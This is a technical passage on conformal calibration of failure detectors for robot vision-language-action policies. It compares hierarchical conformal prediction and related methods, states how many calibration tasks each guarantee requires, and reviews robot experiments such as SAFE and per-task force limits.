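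Lee and colleagues also prove a limit on how conservative HCP can be. If no two scores from different tasks are equal, the probability that a new success stays at or below the threshold is at least 1−α and at most 1−α+2/(K+1). The false-alarm rate is therefore at least α − 2/(K+1). At α = 0.1, this lower bound is zero with 19 tasks, 5% with 39 and 9% with 199.

Lee and colleagues use the same theory to improve the earlier results. They show that pooling CDFs is HCP with a slightly higher target error rate, so its error rate is at most α + (1−α)/(K+1), or 14.5% for 19 tasks at α = 0.1. Repeated subsampling is HCP on resampled data, which lowers the bound on its error rate from 2α to α.

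The simulations compared the methods on data in which observations from the same group were correlated. The target error rate was 20%, where an error means that the true value fell outside the predicted interval.

| Method | Error rate, 10 calibration groups of 2 | Error rate, 50 calibration groups of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling CDFs | 23.4% | 20.5% |
| One observation per group | 18.2% | 19.5% |
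| HCP | 14.5% | 18.7% |

The rates for one observation per group match the rank formula, which gives 2/11 and 10/51. The drawback of this method is that its error rate varies more between datasets. With 50 groups, Lee and colleagues' reported standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 5.6 points across simulated datasets, compared with 3.1 for HCP.

### How many tasks HCP needs

The finite scores have a total weight of K/(K+1). The threshold is finite only if this weight reaches 1−α, which means

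α ≥ 1/(K+1).

A 10% target therefore needs at least 9 calibration tasks, a 5% target at least 19, and a 1% target at least 99. Ordinary conformal prediction requires the same numbers of successes, but here the minimums apply to tasks, so extra rollouts of the same tasks don't help. When Mallick and colleagues ran HCP with ten calibration groups and a 5% target, every interval was infinite.

Few robot experiments have enough tasks. The table gives the lowest usable α for the seen tasks in *SAFE* and for the LIBERO-X split with 175 seen tasks. The last column applies when about half of the seen tasks are used to train the detector.

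| Setting | Seen tasks | Lowest α if all calibrate | Lowest α if about half calibrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimplerEnv, each robot | 3 | 0.25 | 0.33 (2 tasks) |
| LIBERO-10 | 7 | 0.125 | 0.20 (4 tasks) |
| Franka arm, real | 10 | 0.091 | 0.17 (5 tasks) |
| LIBERO-X, one split | 175 | 0.006 | 0.011 (88 tasks) |

Even a finite threshold can be too high to be useful. If all ten seen Franka tasks were used for calibration, with 30 successes each, then at α = 0.1 the tasks' shares of scores above the threshold could add up to at most 0.1 × 11 − 1 = 0.1. At most three of the 300 scores could therefore be above the threshold, compared with 29 for the pooled threshold.

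With the minimum number of tasks, the allowance is zero and the threshold is the highest score of any calibration rollout, so collecting more rollouts per task can only raise the threshold. In an example with nine tasks and α = 0.1, successful rollouts have the same bell-shaped score distribution in every task, and the peak scores of failed rollouts average 2 standard deviations higher. With 20 successes per task, the threshold is typically about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean successful score, and the detector catches about 25% of failures. With 200 successes per task, the threshold rises to about 3.4 and the detector catches about 9%.

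Drawing one success per task does better here. The threshold is the largest of nine scores, typically about 1.4, and the detector catches about 71% of failures with the same 10% guarantee. But the true false-alarm rate depends on nine randomly chosen rollouts. If the tasks don't differ, that rate has a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, the same as for a per-task threshold set with nine successes.

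Real data show a similar pattern. Mallick and colleagues predicted the incomes of recent immigrants in one area of California from data on 20 other areas, with a target miss rate of 10%. HCP's intervals missed only 1.7% of incomes but were $531,000 wide on average. With one person per area, the intervals missed 10.3% and were $249,000 wide on average.

### Tasks that trained the detector

The lowest levels in the table's third column are optimistic, because a task used to train the detector can't also be an exchangeable calibration task. HCP trains the score on some tasks and calibrates on others.

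*SAFE* calibrates on new rollouts of tasks the detector was trained on. Training has already pushed down the scores of successful rollouts on those tasks, but not on unseen tasks. Successes on unseen tasks may therefore have higher scores, even if the unseen tasks were chosen at random.

One baseline in *SAFE* shows how much a score can depend on having seen a task. It measures how far the VLA's features are from those of earlier successes and failures, using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations between features. On SimplerEnv, its AUROC was 0.88 on seen tasks and 0.53 on unseen ones, barely better than chance. SAFE-MLP's AUROC fell only from 0.90 to 0.85. This evidence is indirect because AUROC doesn't measure how high successes score. Part of the drop may also come from comparing rollouts across three seen tasks but within only one unseen task.

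The operator can avoid the split by retraining. With ten tasks, the operator trains ten detectors, leaving out a different task each time, and scores each task's successes with the detector that wasn't trained on it. During a new rollout, all ten detectors run, and the operator compares each one's score with the scores of the task it left out. This approach is called the jackknife+, and Lee and colleagues give a hierarchical version of it. The retraining would be quick for SAFE, whose detectors usually train in under a minute. But the ordinary jackknife+ guarantees only that the error rate is at most 2α, although the actual rate is usually near α. For the ten Franka tasks, the lowest possible α is 0.091, so the guaranteed limit would be 18%, no better than the 17% from splitting the tasks in half.

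### Are robot tasks random draws?

Researchers can make tasks exchangeable by choosing the unseen ones at random, as in the LIBERO-10 and Franka experiments in *SAFE*, just as shuffling a fixed pool of rollouts makes the rollouts exchangeable. If the detector were trained on tasks outside LIBERO-10, HCP's guarantee would hold for a task picked at random from LIBERO-10, whatever tasks it contained.

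The guarantee would hold on average over all 120 ways of choosing three tasks from ten. *SAFE* averages over three splits in simulation and five on the real robot. Each SimplerEnv split has one unseen task out of four for each robot, so with three splits at least one task is never unseen. On their real robot, Podolinsky and colleagues hold out each of eight tasks in turn. Averaging over all the tasks in a set gives the expected result for one picked at random, so it doesn't depend on which task is drawn.

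In the simulated LIBERO-X splits, by contrast, the researchers choose the held-out tasks to create a particular change, such as a new combination of skill, object and location. They note that they can't redraw these tasks between runs, because the tasks define the change the split is meant to test. Tasks chosen for being different are not exchangeable with the rest, so HCP's guarantee doesn't cover them.

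Another eight of their splits each hold out a different skill. If we picked the held-out skill at random, the skills would be exchangeable, but its tasks would not be exchangeable with those of the other skills, so HCP would have to treat each skill as one group. With seven skills for calibration, the lowest usable α is 1/8, however many tasks each skill contains.

#### Related tasks

The same problem arises whenever tasks come in families. The 13 Franka tasks in *SAFE*, for example, include putting a lid on a pot and taking it off, closing a door and closing a drawer, and putting a ball in a bowl with or without a carrot.

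Suppose a benchmark has twelve tasks in six families of two, both tasks in a family always have the same score, and α = 0.1. If we hold out one task and calibrate on the other eleven, HCP's threshold is the highest remaining score. The held-out task's partner is still in the calibration set, so the held-out task's score can never exceed the threshold, and the measured false-alarm rate is 0%. After deployment, the robot is given a task from a seventh family. With all twelve tasks in the calibration set, the threshold is the highest of the six families' scores, and the new task's score exceeds it with probability 1/7, or about 14%. Random splits can therefore make a detector look safer than it will be on new kinds of tasks.

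Treating each family as a single group restores the guarantee if the families are exchangeable. But it leaves only six groups, so the lowest usable α is again 1/7.

#### How tasks get into a benchmark

A benchmark's tasks are not a random sample of what people will ask a robot to do. *SAFE* dropped a SimplerEnv task, picking up a coke can, because the policy succeeded at it 98% of the time. On the real robot, collecting balanced data was practical only for tasks that the robot sometimes completes and sometimes fails.

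An operator's new task is not filtered this way. If easy tasks have low scores, leaving them out of calibration raises the threshold, which reduces false alarms but misses more failures. Leaving out very hard tasks lowers the threshold, which is more dangerous for the false-alarm guarantee.

The LIBERO-10 experiments use VLAs that other researchers had already fine-tuned on LIBERO, so a task can be unseen by the detector but familiar to the policy. A truly new request is unfamiliar to both. The Franka experiments come closer to this situation because the researchers did not train the policy further for their 13 tasks.

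Even rewording the instruction can make a familiar task harder. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, note that each released OpenVLA checkpoint for LIBERO learned ten instructions, each in one wording. When they reworded the instructions of LIBERO-Spatial, OpenVLA's success rate fell from 85.6% to 47.6%. One of the researchers judged that about a third of the rewordings had changed the task, but success fell by a similar amount on the rest. Fine-tuning on varied wordings removed the drop.

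These results are a reason to doubt that benchmark instructions and users' own requests are drawn from the same population. But they are success rates, so they don't show how the peak scores of the remaining successes change.

#### What operators choose to try

Exchangeability also requires that the new task be no more likely than any earlier one to have the highest scores. This assumption is doubtful if people start a robot on easy tasks and move on to harder ones. Conditions can also change between calibration and use. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which calibrates a detector for a two-armed robot, lists operator behavior, the environment, hardware wear and sensor drift as reasons why conformal guarantees don't strictly hold after deployment.

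HCP's strictness provides some protection when a new task's scores are higher than the rest. With 19 tasks that all have the same bell-shaped score distribution, its threshold is about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean at α = 0.1. A new task's scores could be about 0.3 standard deviations higher before its false-alarm rate passed 10%. This margin shrinks as the number of calibration tasks grows and is smaller when the tasks differ.

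An operator can test the assumption only after collecting successes at several new tasks. If three new tasks all have higher average peaks than each of ten earlier ones, the assumption is hard to defend, because exchangeable tasks would have only a 1 in 286 chance of producing this result. By then, the operator may be able to use those successes to calibrate on the new tasks directly.

### When hard tasks have fewer successes

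In simulated benchmarks, hard tasks such as cube stacking produce fewer successes than easy ones. If hard tasks also have higher scores, a task's number of successes helps predict its scores.

Dunn and colleagues assume that the number of observations in each group is fixed before data collection. The Franka data fit this assumption, with 30 successes per task, but the simulated data don't. Lee and colleagues allow the number to depend on the group's distribution, so HCP can handle the simulated data. The proof assumes only that the new task would have produced a list of successes in the same way as the other tasks if the operator had run it as often, so the new task doesn't need an actual list.

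| Method | Bound on false-alarm rate | Condition on the number of successes |
|---|---|---|
| One success per task | α | At least one per task |
| Double conformal | α | The same for every task |
| Pooling CDFs | α + (1−α)/(K+1) | Exchangeable between tasks |
| Repeated subsampling and HCP | α | Exchangeable between tasks |
| Repeated subsampling and HCP | 2α | At least one per task |

Double conformal is the least practical method when task difficulty varies. Dunn and colleagues suggest cutting every group to the size of the smallest, so the hardest task, which would have the smallest group, would limit how much data the operator could use from every other task.

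HCP's condition fails if the operator deliberately collects more data for certain tasks, such as 200 successes at the robot's main job and five at everything else. The main job's list is then longer for a reason that doesn't apply to the new task. HCP still guarantees 2α, because its rule is the same as averaging the p-values over every possible choice of one success per task.

All of these methods leave out tasks with no calibration successes. If the operator holds back 20 rollouts per task, a task with a 10% success rate has a 12% chance of producing no successes, and one with a 2% success rate has a 67% chance. The calibration tasks are therefore easier on average than the full population. If hard tasks have higher scores, the threshold will be too low for a new task from that population.

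HCP gives every task equal weight, so its bound applies to the average of the tasks' false-alarm rates, not to the share of all successes that have false alarms. If a robot attempts many new tasks equally often and the hard ones have the highest false-alarm rates, that share will be lower than the average, because hard tasks supply fewer of the successes. If people mostly repeat the new tasks with high false-alarm rates, the share can exceed α.

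## What can be promised about a particular new task

HCP bounds the chance of a false alarm when the new task is a random draw. But an operator about to start a robot on folding napkins wants to know the false-alarm rate for napkins. No useful threshold can bound this rate without either successes at that task or an assumption about its scores.

Suppose the operator computes a threshold T from successes at other tasks, and T is finite with probability p. For a large enough number M, T is below M with a probability as close to p as we like. If all successes at the new task peak above M, each one triggers a false alarm with a probability close to p. A guarantee for every possible task has to cover this one, so p can be at most α. At α = 0.1, T would have to be infinite with a probability of at least 90%, and a detector with an infinite threshold never raises an alarm.

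The problem remains even when scores are bounded. SAFE-LSTM's scores can't exceed 1, but the successful runs at a new task could all peak just below 1. Making the threshold depend on the instruction doesn't help either, unless the operator assumes something about how instructions relate to scores.

### The scope of the impossibility results

A similar limit applies even when new cases come from the same population as the calibration data. Lee and colleagues summarize the proofs by Lei and Wasserman (2014) and by Barber, Candès and colleagues (2021). Each case has features X and a numerical outcome Y, and the cases are independent draws from one distribution. The goal is an interval for Y whose error rate is at most α at every value of X, whatever the distribution. If no single value of X has a positive probability, as with a continuous measurement, such an interval can't have a finite width.

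For a failure detector, X describes the task, Y is the peak score of a successful rollout, and the interval runs from zero to the threshold. The condition on X means that a new case almost never has the same features as an earlier one, so the result doesn't rule out per-task thresholds for seen tasks, which the robot can repeat as often as needed. It also doesn't apply to methods that assume a particular shape for the score distribution or only bound an average over tasks.

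In *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) extend the limit to groups of data, which they call environments, including when the environments form a discrete list. They add that an approximate guarantee for each environment is still possible.

Sampling tasks at random does not guarantee a false-alarm rate for a particular new task, because the population can contain rare kinds of task. If 1% of tasks involve transparent objects, a sample of 19 tasks has an 83% chance of containing none of them. Their scores could then be arbitrarily high without affecting the calibration data. HCP's guarantee still holds because these tasks can add at most one percentage point to the average false-alarm rate.

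### How many new tasks can go badly

Let F be the new task's false-alarm rate once the operator has fixed the threshold. F varies with the task and the calibration set, and HCP guarantees that its mean is at most α. As with a pooled threshold over seen tasks, a low average limits how often F can be high:

P(F ≥ c) ≤ α/c.

This limit follows from Markov's inequality. At α = 0.1, it is reached exactly if F is 50% for a fifth of tasks and zero for the rest.

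Lee and colleagues propose a stronger guarantee, second-moment coverage, which bounds the mean of F² by α². Markov's inequality applied to F² then gives P(F ≥ c) ≤ (α/c)². The table shows both limits at α = 0.1.

| False-alarm rate on the new task | Chance, if the mean of F is at most 10% | Chance, if the mean of F² is at most 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% or more | at most 50% | at most 25% |
| 50% or more | at most 20% | at most 4% |
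| 100% | at most 10% | at most 1% |

If the robot succeeds twice at the new task, F² is the chance that both successes have false alarms, which happens when the lower of their two peaks exceeds the threshold. The method, HCP², therefore works with pairs of successes:

1. Leave out calibration tasks with fewer than two successes.
2. For each remaining task, form every possible pair of successes and record the lower peak of each pair.
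3. Give every task the same weight, as in HCP, but divide it among the task's pairs. Place one more task's weight at infinity.
4. Set the threshold at the first value where the running total of the weights reaches 1−α².

A task with 20 successes has 190 pairs. Its highest peak is never the lower of a pair, so a single outlier in a task does not affect the threshold.

In the running example, one task in ten has peaks 1.5 standard deviations higher than the rest. With plenty of calibration tasks and α = 0.1, HCP gives the same false-alarm rates as the pooled threshold, 6% on the ordinary tasks and 47% on the high-peak ones, so the mean of F² is 2.5%. HCP² raises the threshold from 1.57 to 2.0, which lowers those rates to 2% and 31% and the mean of F² to 1%, but also lowers the average detection rate from 70% to 54%.

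HCP² also needs many more tasks. Its threshold is finite only if 1/(K+1) ≤ α², so a 10% target requires at least 99 calibration tasks and a 5% target requires at least 399. With all ten seen Franka tasks from *SAFE* used for calibration, the lowest usable α would be about 30%. With all 175 seen tasks of the LIBERO-X split, it would be about 7.5%.

### Can rollouts count as repeated measurements?

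The theorem applies when each case has features X and several measurements of its outcome. Given X, the measurements must be independent draws from one distribution, which is a stronger condition than HCP's exchangeability within groups.

Robot rollouts can fit this model if X is the task and each measurement is the peak score of one successful rollout. X can't be the first camera image, because objects' starting positions vary between rollouts. Those positions have to count as part of the random measurement, so F averages over them.

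Independence requires the operator to set up each rollout afresh. If the robot starts each attempt with the cloth wherever the last attempt left it, consecutive scores may be related. Gradual wear on the gripper would also break the assumption.

The requirement of two successes per task changes the population that the theorem covers. Lee and colleagues prove the bound for tasks weighted by their chance of producing at least two successes. With 20 rollouts per task, this chance is almost 100% at a success rate of 50% but only 61% at a success rate of 10%, so hard tasks count for less. If no task has a success rate below 10%, the mean of F² over the original population is at most 1%/0.61, or 1.6%. The chance that F reaches 50% is then at most 6.6% instead of 4%. The adjustment is unnecessary if the number of successes is unrelated to the task, as in the balanced Franka data.

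The stronger guarantee has a larger drawback with some scores than with others. In a simulation with 1,000 groups of two measurements and a target error rate of 20%, Lee and colleagues made the noise much larger in some groups than in others. The mean of the squared error rate was supposed to stay below 0.04.

| Score | Method | Mean error rate | Mean squared error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores differences in noise | HCP | 20% | 0.111 |
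| Ignores differences in noise | HCP² | 10% | 0.041 |
| Divided by the estimated noise | HCP | 20% | 0.041 |
| Divided by the estimated noise | HCP² | 19% | 0.039 |

With the first score, HCP² could meet its stronger target only by halving the mean error rate, which made the intervals much wider. With the second score, HCP already almost met that target.

The researchers also predicted the behavior of a chaotic system used as a simple model in climate science. HCP² widened the intervals by only 6% for short forecasts but more than doubled their width for longer ones, which were harder to predict. If a failure score's normal range were similar across tasks, HCP² would add only a small margin, as with the short forecasts, but the operator would still need 99 tasks for a 10% target.

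### A bound that holds for most tasks

An operator may prefer a different guarantee, that with 95% probability the new task's false-alarm rate is at most 10%. This requires far fewer tasks than HCP², at least if each task has plenty of data.

Suppose we know, for each of 19 calibration tasks, the exact threshold that would give it a false-alarm rate of 10%. The new task also has such a threshold, but we don't know it. If the tasks are exchangeable, the new task's threshold is the highest of all 20 with probability 1/20. So if we use the highest of the 19 known thresholds, the new task's false-alarm rate exceeds 10% with probability at most 5%.

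More generally, let δ be the acceptable chance that the new task exceeds the target. The shared threshold is the ⌈(1−δ)(K+1)⌉-th smallest of the K task thresholds, and it is finite only if K is at least 1/δ − 1. For a target of 10% and δ = 5%, getting the same guarantee from HCP with Markov's inequality would require running HCP at α = 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5%, which needs at least 199 tasks.

With exactly 19 tasks, the highest-scoring task sets the threshold for every new task. In the example where 10% of tasks have a mean of 1.5, a sample of 19 has an 86% chance of including at least one such task. The threshold is then 2.78, which catches 76% of failures in high-scoring tasks but only 22% in ordinary ones. In the other 14% of samples, the threshold is 1.28, and a new high-scoring task has a false-alarm rate of 59%. The guarantee does not limit how far a task's false-alarm rate can exceed the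 target.

#### Allowing for error in the task thresholds

In practice, the operator has to estimate each task's threshold from a limited number of successes. Duchi and colleagues therefore state their result for a sample of successes instead of the true rate. Their split method is double conformal with level α within tasks and δ across tasks, instead of α/2 for both.

The proof uses a hypothetical list of successes from the new task, produced in the same way as the other tasks' lists. The conformal threshold computed from this list is then exchangeable with the other tasks' thresholds, so it is at most the shared threshold with probability at least 1−δ. When it is, at most a share α of the successes in the new list have false alarms. The successes within a task need not be independent or even exchangeable.

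With 20 successes per task and α = 0.1, each task's threshold is its second-highest peak. With 19 tasks and δ = 0.05, the operator can say with 95% probability that at most one of 20 successes at the new task will have a false alarm. This doesn't bound the task's true false-alarm rate at 10%, because a task with a true rate of 20% still has a 7% chance of producing at most one false alarm in 20 successes.

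The method can set the threshold so high that the detector misses many failures. If all 19 tasks have the same bell-shaped score distribution, the threshold is typically about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the detector catches about 43% of failures in the running example. HCP catches about 65% with the same data. A single hard task can also disable the detector, because a task with fewer than nine successes has an infinite threshold, which makes the shared threshold infinite too. The operator can leave such tasks out, but the guarantee then covers only new tasks that would also produce at least nine successes.

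Duchi and colleagues had too few groups when they predicted dopamine levels from electrode readings. They used five of 15 electrodes to build the predictor and set the interval width, which left only two or three for calibration. For δ below 0.33, the split method returned the whole range of possible values. When they chose δ so that their methods had about the same overall coverage as HCP and its jackknife+ version, the prediction sets were similar in size. Much of the difference between the two approaches is therefore in what they guarantee and how strict a level the user picks.

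#### Allowing for an unlucky set of tasks

The 95% in the earlier statement is an average over sets of calibration tasks. For the operator's 19 tasks, the share of new tasks above the target may be larger than 5%. Even if each task's threshold is exact, there is a 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5%, chance that the highest of the 19 thresholds is too low for more than 10% of new tasks.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *PAC Prediction Sets for Meta-Learning*, control this risk separately. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and meta-learning means training on many tasks so that a model can adapt to a new one from a few examples. Their guarantee has three levels. For a failure detector, an example would be:

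- The false-alarm rate is at most 10%
- for at least 90% of new tasks,
- with 95% confidence over the calibration tasks and their rollouts.

The algorithm splits the 10% allowance for bad tasks in half. It first computes a threshold for each calibration task that keeps the task's true false-alarm rate below 10% with 95% confidence. It then picks a shared threshold that, with 95% confidence, is at least as high as the first step's thresholds would be for 95% of new tasks. A new task's false-alarm rate can exceed 10% if its own threshold would have been too low or if the shared threshold is lower than its own, and each has a probability of at most 5%.

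For 95% confidence in a 10% limit, the first step needs at least 29 successes per task, as any per-task threshold does. The same calculation gives a minimum of 59 tasks for the second step. With these minimums, the shared threshold is the highest of all 1,711 peaks. If the tasks don't differ, it is typically about 3.3 standard deviations above the mean, and the detector catches only about 9% of failures. More data would allow a lower threshold.

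| Guarantee for a new task | Minimum number of calibration tasks | Minimum successes per task |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate averages at most 10% (HCP) | 9 | 1 |
| Mean squared rate is at most 1% (HCP²) | 99 | 2 |
| At most 10% of a sample of successes have false alarms, with 95% probability (Duchi and colleagues) | 19 | 9 |
| True rate is at most 10% for 90% of new tasks, with 95% confidence (Park and colleagues) | 59 | 29 |

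Park and colleagues had far more data than a robot experiment could supply. They used 250 to 500 calibration tasks with 2,500 to 3,000 examples each, and allowed only a 1 in 100,000 chance of an unlucky calibration set. At that confidence level, their method needs at least 225 tasks. In tests on images, text and health surveys, it kept the error rate below 10% on at least 90% of new tasks, while a single threshold computed from the pooled examples did not.

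The image tasks were less varied than their number suggests. Each task was to tell five kinds of object apart, and in all 500 calibration tasks those five came from the same 16 kinds. The test tasks used 20 other kinds. Because the calibration tasks overlap, as related robot tasks do, they are not independent draws from the population of possible tasks. The method worked in this test, but the theorem doesn't explain why it should work on new kinds of object.

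### What a few successes at the new task add

All of these methods apply the same threshold to every new task. If the operator first runs the new task a few times under supervision, the successful runs can show whether that task's scores tend to be high or low.

Duchi and colleagues use a small sample to keep outlying groups from setting the threshold for all the others. If the new task has five successes, the operator also picks five at random from each calibration task. The operator then takes a high quantile of each set of five, such as the 95th percentile, as that task's scale. The operator divides each calibration task's threshold by its scale, applies the rank formula to the results, and multiplies the answer by the new task's scale. A cloth task with high scores then has a large scale as well as a high threshold, so it no longer raises the threshold for a new button task. The researchers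 found that the same rescaling also made HCP's prediction sets notably smaller.

#### Predicting the new task's threshold

Fisch, Schuster and colleagues (2021), in *Few-shot Conformal Prediction with Auxiliary Tasks*, train a small network to predict a task's threshold from a few of its examples. For a failure detector, their method would work like this:

1. On one set of tasks, train the network to predict the 90th percentile of a task's successful peaks from k of those peaks.
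2. On a separate set of calibration tasks, make the same prediction from k successes at each task.
3. Find the smallest correction λ for which the predicted thresholds plus λ would meet the target on average, using the other successes at the calibration tasks and allowing for the unknown new task.
4. For the new task, predict a threshold from its k successes and add λ.

Step 3 applies the HCP calculation to the amount by which each peak exceeds its task's predicted threshold, so it needs at least nine calibration tasks for a 10% target. The guarantee holds even if the network is inaccurate, because λ makes up for its errors on average.

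The theorem assumes that the score distributions of the calibration tasks are known exactly. Fisch and colleagues note that with a finite number of examples, the result still holds on average over the samples. They also give a stricter version that accounts for unlucky samples from the calibration tasks.

In one test, they predicted how strongly molecules would affect a biological target, using 16 measured molecules for each new target. Sixteen is too few for ordinary conformal prediction at 95% coverage, so it gave infinite intervals. The new method gave finite intervals that contained 97% of the true values. At 90% coverage, its intervals were about 20% narrower than ordinary conformal prediction's.

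#### Borrowing a sample size

HCP can't simply add the new task's successes to its calibration data, because its proof requires that all tasks produce their lists of successes in the same way. If the operator stops after six successes at the new task but has 20 to 40 at every other task, the short list makes the new task distinguishable from the rest.

Generalized HCP, which Mallick and colleagues published in August 2026, solves this by giving the new task a "donated" size. Suppose the operator has o successes at the new task:

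1. Keep the calibration tasks with more than o successes.
2. Pick one of them at random as the donor, and treat the new task as if it had the donor's number of successes. The first o are known and the rest are unknown.
3. Remove the donor's scores from the calibration data.
4. Use the first half of the new task's known successes to adapt the score, for example by subtracting their average. Do the same with an equal number of successes at each remaining calibration task.
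5. Give every task equal weight, including the new one, and divide it among the task's remaining successes. The weight of the unknown successes goes to infinity.
6. Set the threshold where the running total reaches 1−α.

For example, suppose there are ten eligible tasks, six known successes at the new task and a donor with 30 successes. Nine calibration tasks remain, so each of them and the new task has a weight of 0.1. Three of the new task's successes are used to adapt the score, which leaves three known and 24 unknown. The weight at infinity is 0.1 × 24/27, or 0.089, compared with 0.1 for HCP with nine tasks. The threshold at α = 0.1 is therefore finite, though still strict.

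The probability of a false alarm on the next success at the new task is at most α, provided that the number of successes at each calibration task is unrelated to the task's score distribution. Generalized HCP needs this condition, unlike ordinary HCP, because step 1 selects tasks by their number of successes. If hard tasks have few successes and high scores, the selection removes them, and the threshold will be too low for a hard new task.

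The balanced Franka data meet this condition, but simulated benchmarks don't if success rates are related to scores. The operator must also fix o in advance. Running the new task until it has succeeded six times is fine, but running it ten times and using however many successes result makes o depend on the task's difficulty. Mallick and colleagues found in their experiments that moderate violations need not have a large effect, but the theorem no longer applies.

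Most of the benefit came from adapting the score. In simulations with a 10% target, the average interval width fell from 34.2 to 26.7 when the method used 20 observations from the new group only for calibration, and to 13.6 when it also used half of them to adapt the score. In the California income data, the average interval narrowed from $523,000 to $316,000 with data from five people in the new area, and to $175,000 with data from 20 people.

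The new successes can also make lower targets possible. With ten eligible groups of 21 observations, Generalized HCP gives finite intervals at a 5% target once the new group has 14 observations. An ordinary per-task threshold needs 19, but the advantage depends on the size of the groups. With ten Franka tasks of 30 successes each, Generalized HCP would need 20 successes at the new task, or 15 if the score were not adapted.

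#### The guarantee is still an average

Fisch et al. and Mallick et al. both guarantee a false-alarm rate averaged over new tasks. The extra successful runs reduce the differences between tasks but don't remove them.

Suppose that the mean peak of successful rollouts varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 1, and that peaks within a task also have a standard deviation of 1. Both follow bell curves. With k successes at the new task, the best estimate of its mean is k/(k+1) times their average, measured from the overall mean of all tasks. The threshold is this estimate plus a constant that keeps the average false-alarm rate at 10%. With plenty of calibration tasks, and failed peaks averaging 2 above successful ones, the results are:

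| Successes at the new task | Average detection rate | Chance that the new task's false-alarm rate exceeds 20% | Expected false-alarm rate for a task with a mean of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 17% | 57% |
| 1 | 64% | 15% | 31% |
| 5 | 72% | 9% | 16% |
| 9 | 73% | 6% | 14% |
| 20 | 75% | 2% | 12% |

The false-alarm rate averages 10% in every row. But a task with unusually high scores has an expected rate above 10% even after 20 successes, because its estimated mean is pulled toward that of the other tasks. Fisch and colleagues prove that their method approaches the target for each task as k grows, if the predicted threshold approaches the true one.

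With nine successes, the operator can instead give the new task its own threshold, which keeps the expected false-alarm rate at or below 10% however unusual the task's scores are. But that threshold is less stable, and the true rate has a 13% chance of exceeding 20%, compared with 6% in the table. Borrowing from other tasks is better if the new task resembles them, but a separate threshold is safer if the operator has reason to think the new task is different.

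## What robot experiments have measured

The most direct test of a pooled threshold would compare each task's false-alarm rate under that threshold with its rate under the task's own threshold. *SAFE* pools calibration successes across tasks but doesn't report rates for individual tasks. *VLA-FAIL* reports them but calibrates each task separately, so its results don't show what pooling would have done. Most of the evidence on pooling therefore consists of averages over several tasks and one experiment on a related problem.

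### How many successes a task's rate needs

Few robot experiments collect enough data to measure a single task's false-alarm rate well. Suppose the true rate is 10% and we test the detector on 20 successful rollouts. We expect two false alarms, but there is a 12% chance of seeing none. There is a 96% chance of seeing four or fewer, so observed rates from 0% to 20% are ordinary.

With ten such tasks, there is a 76% chance that at least one has an observed rate of 20% or more, even if all ten have the same true rate. A table of ten observed rates would therefore look uneven under any threshold. If the threshold also comes from only 20 successes, the true rate varies too, and the chance of observing more than 20% on a given task rises from 4% to 9%.

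An operator needs about 80 successes at a task to have an 80% chance of detecting that the false-alarm rate is 20% rather than 10%, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. *SAFE*'s experiments on a real Franka arm have 30 successes per task. The LIBERO-X data of Podolinsky and colleagues contain 2,180 rollouts of 218 tasks, of which 922 succeeded, or about four per task.

### One limit for ten objects

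The clearest example of a shared limit that suits some tasks and not others comes from how Singh and colleagues defined unsafe movements. Their simulated robot picks up ten different objects, and they first tried labeling a movement unsafe if it pressed on something with more than 50 newtons of force, using the same limit for all ten objects.

To check the 50-newton limit, they replayed 50 expert demonstrations of each task in the simulator and recorded the highest contact force in each, which is the equivalent of a failure detector's peak score. The limit flagged 92% of the demonstrations with butter and 22% of those with tomato sauce. It flagged almost none of those with cream cheese, because the 99th percentile of their peak forces was only 28 newtons.

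The researchers replaced the shared force limit with a separate limit for each task. Each limit was 10 newtons above the 99th percentile of the experts' peak forces on that task, or 50 newtons if that was higher. The table shows five of the ten tasks.

| Object | 99th percentile of expert peaks | Limit for the task | Robot's candidate movements above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cream cheese | 28 N | 50 N | 0% |
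| Milk | 64 N | 74 N | 9.8% |
| Tomato sauce | 71 N | 81 N | 16.3% |
| Ketchup | 89 N | 99 N | 15.2% |
| Butter | 250 N | 260 N | 1.7% |

The researchers would have labeled 45% of the robot's movements unsafe with a threshold shared across tasks, and they report 8.6% with a separate threshold for each task.

The shared limit of 50 newtons was a round number, not a conformal threshold. A conformal threshold computed from all 500 demonstrations at a 10% target would be somewhat higher, because the 46 butter and 11 tomato-sauce demonstrations above 50 newtons are already more than a tenth of the total. Butter would probably still account for most of the alarms, as expected from the theory for a task whose peaks are far above the rest.

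### Shared and separate thresholds for abstaining

In Singh and colleagues' abstention experiment, described earlier, the worst task met its 5% limit in more data splits with per-task thresholds than with a pooled one, but the robot acted on fewer decisions.

The ketchup, milk and tomato sauce tasks accounted for 87% of the failures under the shared threshold. With separate thresholds, these three tasks met the limit in 93%, 95% and 94% of splits, compared with 71%, 79% and 78% under the shared threshold.

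Part of this improvement may come from stricter thresholds overall. The calibration rule adds one to both the number of unsafe movements the robot would have executed in the calibration set and the number of decisions, then requires the first total to be at most 5% of the second. With 375 calibration decisions, a shared threshold can allow 17 unsafe movements, all of which can come from the same task. Each separate threshold is calibrated on only about 38 decisions. Allowing even one unsafe movement would give 2/39, or 5.1%, so each of the ten separate thresholds has to exclude every unsafe movement in its calibration set.

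The share of splits that meet a limit is also a noisy measure for a single task. Each test set has about 38 decisions per task, of which the robot executes around 30. A task meets a 5% limit only if at most one of those 30 movements is unsafe. A task whose true unsafe share is exactly 5% meets the limit only about 55% of the time. The true share has to be well below 5% for a task to meet the limit in 93% of splits.

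The paper also tests the score on tasks left out of its training data. When the researchers trained it on seven tasks and tested it on the other three, tomato sauce met the limit in 74% of splits, milk in 71% and ketchup in 42%. When all ten tasks were in the training data, the figures were 83%, 79% and 71%. Ketchup, the task with the worst results under a shared threshold, also had the largest drop when it was left out of training.

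The exact figures are uncertain. They come from one preprint, and all of its experiments are in simulation. The reported total is 8.6%, but the ten listed task rates average 4.9%. These figures would agree only if the ketchup, milk and tomato sauce tasks supplied about 59% of the movements, which conflicts with the paper's assumption elsewhere that all ten tasks have about the same number of decisions.

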